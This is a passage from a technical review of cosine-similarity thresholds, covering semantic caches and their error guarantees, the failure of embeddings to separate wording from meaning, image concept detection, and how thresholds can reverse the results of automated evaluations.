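The next query then has at most a probability $\alpha$ of getting a wrong stored answer. If we knew its label, we could find the lowest threshold at which at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ queries, the $n$ labelled ones and the new one, get wrong answers. If the queries are interchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of getting a wrong answer at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. Its label is unknown, so the method adds 1 to the error count as if the new query were an error. The method's threshold is therefore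 never lower than the one we would find with the label.

With 300 labelled queries and a target of 1%, the rule allows two errors, since 3/301 is just under 1%. The 300 include queries that the cache wouldn't answer, so this error rate is a share of all queries.

The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible sets of labelled queries. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target. *TRACE* (2026), a method for deciding what a language-model agent can discard from its cache, split its data at random 400 times in each of eight settings. The average loss on the held-out data was below the target in all eight, but only 62% to 75% of the individual splits met the target. Some of the misses probably come from chance variation in the held-out data. The difference between average and individual results still matters for a system like the one in *Taming Variability*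 (2025), which calibrates a single gate once and then uses it to decide whether to send a language model's output, regenerate it or pass the case on.

### A threshold frozen too early

Both guarantees assume that the labelled and future queries come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. This assumption can fail when the cache grows, because more candidates mean more false matches, or when people start asking about different topics.

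Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, used conformal risk control to set a semantic cache's threshold on the first 10% of a stream of queries, then left it fixed. One stream had 45,000 classification queries sorted by class, so the first 10% didn't represent the rest. The target error rate was 1% of all queries, but the actual rate was 11.4% to 12.5% across five runs. The cache answered about 62% of the queries, so nearly one in five of the answers it returned was wrong.

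The same procedure met targets of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on four other streams, three in random order and one a mixture of datasets. The method therefore worked where its assumption was roughly true, but the operator could not tell from the frozen threshold when it wasn't.

### One curve for each stored prompt

The semantic cache vCache, which Schroeder and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, has a separate rule for each stored prompt and keeps learning as it runs. In their classification benchmark, the best threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.0, depending on the stored prompt.

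For each new question, vCache finds the nearest stored prompt and computes their cosine similarity $s$. Each stored prompt has a record of the earlier questions that were nearest to it and were sent to the language model. The record holds each question's cosine and whether the stored answer matched the model's fresh one. vCache fits a Platt sigmoid, $\mathcal{L}(s;t,\gamma)$, to this record to estimate the probability that the stored answer is right, where $t$ is the cosine at which that probability is one half and $\gamma$ is the sigmoid's steepness.

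A curve fitted to a few labels is uncertain, so vCache replaces $t$ with a higher, more pessimistic value $t'$ from a confidence band. If the true $t$ is at most $t'$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the stored answer is right with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(s;t',\gamma)$. vCache tries many values of $\varepsilon$ and keeps the highest lower bound, $p$.

It then works out how often to ask the language model again. Let $e$ be the probability of asking. vCache counts every fresh answer as correct, so an error requires it to use the stored answer and the stored answer to be wrong. The probability of this is at most $(1-e)(1-p)$, and keeping it within the target $\alpha$ requires

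$$(1-e)(1-p)\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{1-p}$$

If the target error rate is 1% and the stored answer has a 95% chance of being right, $e$ must be at least 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%.

| Chance that the stored answer is right | How often vCache must ask again, with a 1% target |
| --- | --- |
| 99% or more | never |
| 98% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |

vCache decides each case by a random draw with this probability. If it asks the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds a label to the stored prompt's record. In the published algorithm, it stores the new question only if the answers differ.

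The proof assumes that the queries are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that a sigmoid describes the true probabilities. The sigmoid assumption matters because without an assumed shape, even 42 labels with no errors would bound the error rate only at about 7%. In a run on chat prompts, Schroeder and colleagues checked the shape on the two stored prompts with the most labels, which had only 42 and 33. Both curves looked roughly S-shaped, and so did the curve for all the stored prompts together, but this is little evidence about any one prompt with a handful of labels.

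The rule can also miss later changes, because once the estimated chance reaches 99%, vCache stops checking at that cosine and no longer collects the labels that could reveal them.

### What the separate curves gain

Schroeder and colleagues built four benchmarks: 60,000 chat prompts, made from 3,500 real prompts and machine-written paraphrases of them; 45,000 classification prompts; 150,000 web searches; and a mixed set of 27,500 prompts. They compared vCache with GPTCache, which uses one fixed threshold, and tested both systems with ordinary and fine-tuned encoders.

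vCache stayed within its target throughout. Compared with fixed thresholds, it reached up to 12.5 times the hit rate, or as little as one twenty-sixth of the error rate. On the classification prompts, it beat all the baselines only for targets above 1.5%. A further test on the chat prompts separates the parts of the method. Error rates are shares of all queries.

| Method | Error rate | Hit rate |
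| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 5.2% | 67% |
| One learned curve for all prompts, 3% target | 2.5% | 26% |
| Separate curves without a confidence band | 2.1% | 68% |
| vCache, 2% target | 0.5% | 41% |
| vCache, 5% target | 2.0% | 54% |

The separate curves produce the gain in hits. The confidence band removes part of that gain, lowering the hit rate from 68% to 54% at an error rate of about 2%, but only the version with the band has a guarantee.

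### Most prompts never collect enough labels

Later tests by Cui and colleagues showed that vCache often stays further below its error target than it needs to. On shuffled chat, classification and search queries, its error rate was only 12% to 55% of the target. vCache uses a stored answer only after the stored prompt has at least four labels, and with a 1% target, 33% to 64% of its decisions involved prompts with fewer than four. Choosing the best threshold for each stored prompt in hindsight would have given at least four times the hit rate.

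Despite its caution, vCache missed its error target in one of the 15 combinations of stream and target. On the sorted classification queries with a target of 2%, its error rate was 1.13 times the target on average and 1.43 times in the worst run. This was a much smaller failure than the frozen threshold's.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, copied vCache's decision rule line by line from its public code and got far lower hit rates than two other tests. With error-rate targets from 1% to 7%, the cache answered 1.2% to 3.6% of chat prompts, 0.8% to 3.1% of searches and 0.1% to 0.9% of questions from the website Quora. For chat prompts at a 3% target, the hit rate was 46% in Schroeder and colleagues' test, 35% in Cui and colleagues' and 3.1% in Xin and Abouelseoud's, although all three used the same encoder.

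The reason for the gap isn't clear. Xin and Abouelseoud stored every request, which spreads the labels over more prompts than the published algorithm would. But Cui and colleagues also stored every question that went to the model, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The order of the queries also differed, and small details have large effects. vCache starts each record with two artificial labels, a wrong answer at a cosine of 0 and a right one at 1. An early version of the copy left them out, and adding them raised the hit rate by a factor of 4 to 29. Xin also sells a service that checks cached answers, so an independent test would be useful.

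Some shortage of labels is unavoidable if each prompt has to prove itself. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied when a language-model agent can safely reuse a stored result. To tell a result that is right with probability $r_1$ from one that is right with probability $r_0$, at a risk $\delta$ of trusting the worse one, a test needs about

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r_1\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}+(1-r_1)\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}}$$

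checked uses. Telling 99% from 95% at a risk of 5% takes about 120. Few stored questions will come up that often, and the right answer to a rare one may change first.

### Agreement with the model isn't truth

vCache's guarantee covers agreement with the language model's fresh answer, whether or not that answer is true. On the questions that Zhou and colleagues used, the model Qwen3-8B was right 63% of the time when the answer took two steps of reasoning and 19% when it took four. A cache could agree with it on 99% of the four-step questions, meet a target of 1% and still give mostly wrong answers.

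For answers longer than a few words, vCache uses a language model to check whether the stored and fresh answers are equivalent, so the guarantee also depends on this judge. When Cui and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B as the judge with the larger Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted fewer matches, vCache's hit rate on chat prompts fell by about half. With a target error rate of 1%, it fell from 6.7% to 3.0%.

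The benchmarks' labels are also unreliable. For chat prompts and searches, they record whether two questions belong to the same group, which isn't quite the same as whether one answer suits both. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample without seeing the labels. They estimate that 81% to 88% of the supposed errors at cosines of 0.97 or more were acceptable reuses. Many of these involved questions that differed only in word order.

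Correcting for this lowers the error rate of a fixed threshold of 0.97 on the chat prompts from 5.2% to about 1%, at a hit rate of 73%. The correction relies on a small sample and a single reviewer, but if it is roughly right, the fixed thresholds in these comparisons were much safer than they looked. vCache's measured errors would fall too, so the correction doesn't reverse the comparison at equal error rates, but it does weaken the case for giving up so many hits.

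Labels can also be too lenient. The reviewer rejected three of the 25 pairs of searches that were labeled as matches in the benchmark and had cosines between 0.80 and 0.97. Cui and colleagues' reviewers also found the search labels too lenient.

### Sharing labels and the error budget

vCache limits the expected error on every query separately, although most operators care about the total. Suppose 90 of 100 queries have a stored answer with a 99.9% chance of being right, and the other ten have one with a 95% chance. Using all 100 stored answers would produce 0.59 errors on average, within a target of 1%. vCache would send eight of the ten riskier queries to the language model and produce only 0.19.

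Cui and colleagues' alternative, Surplus, limits the total error. It shares labels among paraphrases, so a stored prompt with no labels of its own can be judged using theirs. It then sorts queries by estimated risk and uses stored answers for as many of the safest ones as the limit on estimated total error allows.

As an audit, Surplus also sends the model a random fifth of the queries it would have answered from the cache. For every query audited, about four others get a stored answer, so each error found in the audit represents about four that reached users. This estimate is correct on average, whatever order the queries arrive in. If the estimated errors exceed the target, Surplus becomes stricter.

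| Queries, with a 1% target | vCache hit rate | Surplus hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Classification, sorted by class | 38.9% | 36.4% |
| Mixed datasets | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Surplus kept its error rate at or below 84% of the target for all three targets on all five streams. The evidence that it stays within the target is experimental, though, because an audit that is right on average can still miss a run of errors. Without the running check and the fresh labels for its risk estimates, Surplus exceeded the target by up to 23% on the sorted queries.

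Another remedy keeps vCache's rule and improves the score. In *MVR-cache*, Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) trained a small model to split each prompt into segments. Their score matches every segment with the most similar one in the other prompt and averages the results in both directions. They report up to 37% more hits than the best earlier method. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches with a 1% error target, MVR-cache had a hit rate of 3.17%, compared with 3.01% for vCache in the same code and 5.95% for Surplus with the same encoder. The gain over vCache may have been small because a better score doesn't give a stored prompt more labels.

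### Checking an answer before using it

Xin and Abouelseoud tested a second model that checks doubtful matches. The cache uses a stored answer directly when the cosine similarity is 0.97 or more, and calls the language model when it is below a lower threshold, such as 0.80. Between the two thresholds, a small model decides whether the stored answer fits the new question. A perfect checker would raise the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points on chat prompts and 28 on web searches, compared with a fixed threshold at the same error rate.

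Real checkers achieved much less of this. A ready-made one gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat prompts, but on searches it did worse than a fixed threshold in five of six tests and tied in the other. After training on labelled matches from each dataset, the checker beat a fixed threshold in all 18 tests, by at most 6.9 points on chat prompts, 2.3 on searches and 0.9 on Quora questions. It adds roughly 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average. It doesn't guarantee an error rate by itself, so its threshold still has to be calibrated.

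Training the checker can make it worse when the data change. In customer-support messages to the cable company Comcast, 1.0% of the doubtful matches were reusable in the training period, compared with 5.2% later. Training lowered the checker's AUROC on the later messages from 0.86 to 0.68. A simple test for a change in the share of reusable matches raised an alarm after 664 of the 1,106 later examples. It raised none on Amazon's support messages, where the share stayed stable. The test still needs someone to label recent matches.

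How a monitor weights those labels affects how soon it detects a change. Many agent memories count successes and failures equally, and Zhou and colleagues show that this slows detection when a stored result becomes only partly wrong. If the result's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. With these weights and a false alarm rate of about one in 160,000 uses, their monitor detects the change within 41 uses, compared with about 230 for equal weights.

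## When does no threshold work?

A threshold can guarantee an error rate and still accept few matches. If matches and non-matches have similar scores, the only way to limit wrong acceptances is to reject nearly everything.

### How much overlap costs

Suppose the scores of matches and non-matches are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations from its mean. Then

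$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{error rate at the midpoint}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac d2\right)$$

At the midpoint between the two averages, the system misses the same share of matches as it wrongly accepts of non-matches.

| AUROC | Both error rates at the midpoint | Matches found if 1% of non-matches may pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 30% |
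| 0.79 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1% |

Calibration doesn't change this table, because it relabels the scores without reordering them.

The overlap between match and non-match scores depends on the non-matches as well as the encoder. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.80 separated duplicate questions from other pairs with minimal overlap. Xin and Abouelseoud found heavy overlap among similar Quora questions, even when a model read both questions together to score them. Some of those pairs are worded almost identically but ask about different things, such as George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush.

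A score can also track a different property from the one the threshold is meant to check. Suppose 90% of the calibration pairs with a cosine of 0.96 have the same meaning. The fitted map then gives every pair at 0.96 a 0.9 probability of having the same meaning, even if the pair is an instruction and its opposite.

### Wording and meaning

"Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. A faithful paraphrase of either instruction might share almost no words with it. In an August 2026 audit of thresholds used to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, Frias found an average word overlap of about 0.72 between instructions and their natural reversals, but only about 0.06 between instructions and faithful full rewrites.

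The audit lists these shipped thresholds:

| Component | What it decides | Cosine threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "drift guard" in one deployed agent system | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? | 0.60 |
| Answer grader in the LlamaIndex library | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| Semantic cache | Can this stored answer be reused? | 0.80 |
| Redundancy filter in the LangChain library | Is this document redundant? | 0.95 |

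Frias also read 11 other passages of public code that looked like similarity checks. Nine of them applied a cosine threshold, with values from 0.30 to 0.95.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias paired each original text with four others, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and close or distant wording. The decision in one task is whether two hypotheses make the same claim, and in the other whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. With ten originals per task, this gives 80 pairs. Frias matched the word overlap of the same-decision and opposite-decision texts without using any encoder, then scored all the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders.

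Invented scores show why all four cells matter:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same decision | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Opposite decision | 0.90 | 0.70 |

People usually write a contradiction by changing a word or two, and an agreement by composing a new sentence. An ordinary test set therefore compares the 0.90 cell with the 0.75 cell. Every contradiction scores above every agreement, so the AUROC is 0 and the encoder appears to rate opposite meanings as more similar than matching ones. Within each column, however, pairs with the same decision always score higher, so the AUROC is 1. The decision does affect the score, but less than the wording does.

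The real encoders behaved similarly. When Frias compared only close opposites with distant agreements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. With wording held fixed, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. All nine configurations separated close wording from distant wording far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

A single threshold can also fail when an encoder separates the decisions perfectly within each column, as it does in the invented scores. There, a threshold of 0.92 rejects the distant agreements, and one of 0.72 accepts the close contradictions. Either way, the balanced accuracy (the average of the share of matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected) is 0.75. In the audit, the best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias then tested all nine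 configurations on both tasks, using five thresholds found in shipped software or vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525, while accepting every pair would give 0.5.

Some evidence favours embeddings. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high word overlap, the two best configurations, using the encoders bge and mxbai, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. There were few pairs, so the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Even if the estimates are right, they apply only to pairs with close wording. A threshold at the midpoint between the two groups would still have error rates of 18% to 28%, assuming normally distributed scores.

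### A check that approved everything

The drift guard used an encoder that did no better than chance on the four-cell test. Frias tested the guard on 56 changes that broke an instruction's meaning, and it caught none. All 56 had cosines of at least 0.832, well above the threshold of 0.60. One changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.9608.

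The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so the count of 0 out of 56 mostly shows that the threshold was far too low. But no threshold achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data. Changing "must" to "should" was especially hard to detect. On one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened this way scored above every faithful rewrite.

Taking word overlap into account allows different thresholds for close and distant wording, but it did not work reliably on new pairs. Frias fitted a logistic regression on cosine and word overlap to the 80 pairs, then applied it unchanged to the guard's two test sets. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the project's own set but 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session, where Frias had predicted at least 0.70. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the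 second, so the relationship between wording and meaning had changed. Switching to mxbai gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 and 0.433 on the two sets.

The drop from 0.750 to 0.533 is uncertain because the first set has only five faithful rewrites. Each one accounts for 0.10 of the balanced accuracy, so classifying two of them differently would explain most of the drop. The result shows that 0.750 wasn't a dependable estimate, but it doesn't prove that the repair is worthless.

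The rest of the audit is small too. One model generated the four-cell texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions, and a single annotator labelled them. The separate writing session was an isolated AI session, not an independent person. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end and tested the library components on these same texts rather than in real use.

Larger studies support the main finding about wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, such as by replacing Paris with Madrid. With a general sentence encoder, the original and altered answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, even though they contradicted each other. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, edited documents to support the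 opposite of a claim, producing about 63,000 pairs. The two versions' scores for the same search query differed by a median of about 0.01 with both Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Jina encoder. A threshold that accepts one version will therefore nearly always accept the other.

### Present in the picture, or only expected there?

CLIP can give a concept a high score because it fits the scene, even if it isn't visible. This error is called concept hallucination. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared scores for object parts, such as paws, to separate the effect of seeing the part from the effect of seeing the right class of object. The table shows results for three datasets, with cosines again multiplied by 100. The failure rate is how often a group of images without the part had a higher average score than the group with it.

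| Images | Rise in score when the part is visible | Rise in score from the right class alone | Failure rate | AUROC for visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 0.17 | 4.36 | 40% | 0.495 |
| Birds | −0.03 | 2.88 | 50% | 0.485 |
| Monuments | 0.07 | 1.38 | 40% | 0.550 |

Guessing would give a failure rate of 50%. The class raised the score by at least 1.38 points, while whether the part was visible hardly changed it. Some of this may come from the choice of images, because photographs without the part were more often close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say raise scores.

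They also tried to remove the influence of the scene. CLIP's score is roughly a sum of contributions from the network's components and the image's patches. They used images with the concept outlined to find components that responded mainly inside the outline, and gave those components more weight. This raised the AUROC only to between 0.533 and 0.596.

CLIP does much better with whole objects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for whether an object is present in COCO photographs. Most photographs without a given object probably show a different kind of scene, so this result could partly reflect how well the object fits the scene. The test with parts separates presence from fit more strictly.

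Similarity scores mishandle negation when matching text to images, as they do when comparing texts. Alshehri and colleagues found that "no X" ranked photographs in nearly the same order as "a X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. Photographs without the object should score higher for "no X", but the AUROC was 0.11. Five of the six models they tested had been fine-tuned to handle negation or sentence structure, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.19.

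A system can handle negation by scoring the object alone and applying the "not" afterwards. If $p$ is the evidence that X is present, using $1-p$ as the score for "no X" gives an AUROC of 0.887. For "umbrella and no person", the system can test the two concepts separately and combine the answers. This works only if the encoder can detect each concept, so it wouldn't help with the hidden paws.

### Models that read both texts

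An encoder embeds each text separately, so it can't adapt its summary of a text to the comparison. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and returns one score, which lets it compare "withhold" directly with "administer". But it has to run for every pair. Comparing 10,000 documents with one another takes about 50 million runs, whereas embedding them takes only 10,000. At the 33 milliseconds per run that Xin and Abouelseoud measured for a small cross-encoder on a CPU server, 50 million consecutive runs would take 19 days.

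In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) compared how well several kinds of model handle negation. Each test item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one for each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing passes 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation always fails because it ranks the same document first for both queries.

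| Model | Type | Items passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | encoder | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | encoder | 39.0% |
| nli-deberta-v3-base | inference model | 30.2% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | language model | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | language model | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | language model | 77.3% |

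People pass every item. Several cross-encoders and small language models did poorly, so processing both texts together isn't enough by itself. Newer models may do better than these.

Fine-tuning on negation raised one encoder's score from 11% to about 50%, but made its ordinary search results worse. The improvement carried over to a second negation dataset, where the queries exclude something, for the cross-encoder but not for the encoder or the language model tested.

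Cross-encoders also need training for the decision at hand. Xin and Abouelseoud used one to check doubtful cache matches, and training it on labelled matches raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat prompts, from 0.60 to 0.71 for searches, and from 0.63 to 0.74 for Quora questions. Before training, 67.5% of the doubtful search matches in the top 5% by cross-encoder score were correct, compared with 73.2% of those in the top 5% by cosine similarity. Training took six to 43 minutes on a CPU for the chat and search data, but it made the model worse once more than about 30% of the labels were wrong.

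Inference models are cross-encoders trained to decide whether one text implies another. They have trouble with texts of different lengths, because a long answer can imply a short one even when the short one doesn't imply the long one. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.29 between correct answers such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence saying the same thing. In Frias's audit, an inference model reached an AUROC of 0.831 on the project's own test set but 0.533 on the separately written one.

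Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder for the decision itself. It reads each answer together with the question, and training pulls correct answers to the same question together and pushes incorrect ones away from them. They used it to estimate a language model's uncertainty from how much its sampled answers agree. These estimates had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The similarity score is still a cosine, so ten answers need ten encoder runs instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. The method needs a question that specifies which fact matters, and a check on free-standing instructions doesn't have one.

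### Language models as judges

A large language model can read the question, the reference and the answer, then give a verdict directly. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, compared several such judges with human markers on 150 answers, and each agreed with the humans more than 96% of the time. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a majority vote of judges matched human marking on 184 of 200 answers (92%) about scientific documents.

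Judging how similar two comments are is harder. In *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa et al., 2026), two people rated the similarity of 120 pairs of comments on student essays. The best embedding method had a correlation of about 0.67 with the average rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.81, but the small GPT-5 nano reached only 0.60, so replacing an embedding with a language model can make the results worse. The language models scored 50 pairs per batch to reduce the cost.

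Judges can also disagree about whether two claims contradict each other. Abrishamchian and colleagues asked two language models whether a claim and its negated version could both be true, and the models gave the same answer only about 53% of the time. One of the models had written the negated claims and revised those that failed its own check, which probably made it too likely to approve them.

Judging every pair takes a lot of computation, so many systems use embeddings to find candidates and a stricter check to decide. The cache in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reuses a stored answer only if the match also passes several checks for differences common in business questions. In a test of 200 queries, 146 had no valid stored answer. All 146 passed the embedding threshold, but the later checks rejected every one. If those queries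 were a random sample of such cases, we could be 95% confident that the rate of wrong reuse is below about 2%. But the developers designed these checks around known kinds of failure, so the checks might miss unfamiliar differences.

The embedding threshold also limits what such a system can find. The cache missed seven of the 54 valid reuses because those pairs had cosines too low to pass the threshold and reach the later checks. Lowering the threshold would recover some of them, but would also send more pairs to the later checks, which take more computation.

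### Detectors trained to answer yes or no

For images, the closest alternative is a detector trained on images with and without the concept. Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) outlines every object that matches a short phrase. A separate output estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. Each object's own score is multiplied by this probability, so the rest of the model mainly has to locate the objects.

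Carion and colleagues scored yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. SAM 3 scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. In a shorter training run, adding 30 absent concepts per image, chosen to fool the model, raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. Replacing SAM 3's probability with the output of a larger model trained to check its results raised the full model's score from 0.82 to 0.86.

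This approach needs far more labelling than a cosine threshold. SAM 3's main training set covers 4 million phrases, and people checked or corrected much of it. The model also takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end GPU, and part of it has to run again for each new phrase. Comparing a stored CLIP embedding with a new phrase takes almost no computation.

Models that read an image and a question together can still mistake an object that fits the scene for one that is there. *ORIC* (2025) asked such models about absent objects that CLIP scored highly for the image. The models correctly rejected significantly fewer of these than of other absent objects.

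Different detectors' scores don't share a common scale. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 forest images that contained no people. At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP produced false detections in every image, about 21 per image. OmDet-Turbo produced them in 43% of the images, GroundingDINO in 27%, and OWLv2 in none.

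## How do thresholds change what an automated evaluation concludes?

When an automated evaluation marks answers by similarity, it reports the share that reached the threshold. This share includes wrong answers that passed and leaves out right answers that failed. If the true success rate is $r$, the reported rate is

$$r_{\text{reported}}=r\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-r)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are again the true and false positive rates. If two systems have different error rates, the worse one can get the better reported result.

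### How the worse system wins

Suppose two invented systems each answer 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Right answers accepted | 280 | 270 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 105 |
| Reported success rate | 31% | 37.5% |

System A is ten points better than system B, but the evaluation scores B 6.5 points higher. That difference is about three standard errors, so it would pass an ordinary significance test, and testing more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

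Equal error rates shrink the difference between two systems but can't reverse their order, as long as the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate. If both systems had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the evaluation would report 38% for A and 31% for B, so A's ten-point lead would become seven.

A fairly small shift in scores is enough to produce the error rates in the table. If all the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, B's right answers score about 0.76 standard deviations higher than A's, and its wrong answers about 0.61 higher. On average, B's answers are a little closer to the reference answers, whether or not they are right.

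Researchers often check a result by trying several thresholds. Here that check would find nothing wrong:

| Threshold moved by | Reported for A | Reported for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 standard deviation | 53% | 64% |
| −0.5 | 41% | 50% |
| 0 | 31% | 37.5% |
| +0.5 | 21% | 28% |
| +1 | 13% | 20% |

B leads at every threshold, so this result is less fragile than one where the order changes with the threshold, but the order could still be wrong.

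Style is one possible cause of such a shift. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, split an embedding into a part $c$, which carries the property a researcher wants to measure, and a part $z$, which carries everything else, such as topic, style and length. If the two parts use separate coordinates, the cosine of two texts is

$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\|c_1\|^2+\|z_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_2\|^2+\|z_2\|^2}}$$

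If $c$ has length 1 and $z$ has length 3 in every text, the denominator is 10. A wrong answer written exactly like the reference might have $c_1\cdot c_2=-1$ and $z_1\cdot z_2=9$, for a cosine of 0.80. A right answer in a different style, with $c_1\cdot c_2=1$ and $z_1\cdot z_2=5$, has a cosine of 0.60. In an audit of meaning checks, Frias found that wording also affected real encoders' scores more than meaning did.

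Answer length can also matter because many evaluations split an answer into statements and keep the best match. If each wrong statement independently has a 5% chance of passing, an answer with three wrong statements has a 14% chance of at least one passing. If B made three statements for every one of A's, this difference in length alone would nearly account for B's false positive rate.

### A lead at one threshold out of six

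In one comparison of methods for rewriting research requests, the winner depended on the threshold. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes G-STEER, a model trained to add a user's goals and preferences to a request before an AI research agent starts work. To evaluate it, Yoon and Lee used GPT-5.4 to list the personal factors in each rewritten request and the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare these factors with 418 reference targets from 45 test cases. A target counts as covered if its highest cosine similarity with any factor is at least 0.55, which they describe as an intermediate setting among the thresholds they tried.

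The table gives the share of targets covered, weighted by importance, for four of the six methods they compared at several thresholds.

| Method | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-STEER | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CEP-Clarify+Rewrite | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Memory+Clarification | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
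| Direct Rewrite | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

G-STEER leads only at a threshold of 0.55, and the same is true on the other two measures Yoon and Lee report, F1 and the coverage of essential targets. At the other five thresholds, CEP-Clarify+Rewrite, an earlier method that questions the user at length, leads on all three. Direct Rewrite, which asks the user nothing, also changes rank, from third of the six methods at 0.45 to last at 0.55.

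G-STEER's lead at the 0.55 threshold is also small. Without the weights, it covered 166 of the 418 targets and CEP-Clarify+Rewrite covered 160. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 cut G-STEER's weighted coverage by more than 60%, so the threshold affected coverage far more than the choice between these two methods did.

Training may also have biased the comparison in G-STEER's favor. It rewarded G-STEER for high cosines between its factors and the training targets, probably using the same encoder as the evaluation. The model could therefore have learned phrasings that the encoder scores highly, which would give it a higher false positive rate than a method trained without this reward.

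Yoon and Lee don't claim that G-STEER is better at every threshold. G-STEER asked an average of 4.1 questions per request, compared with 12.0 for CEP-Clarify+Rewrite, an advantage that doesn't depend on cosines. Yoon and Lee also gave the rewritten requests to two research agents and had GPT-5.4 rate how well the reports suited the user. G-STEER's reports scored 4.35 and 5.70 with the two agents, against 4.25 and 5.53 for CEP-Clarify+Rewrite. The evidence that G-STEER achieves similar coverage with about a third of the questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it achieves higher coverage.

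### A stable ranking, partly checked

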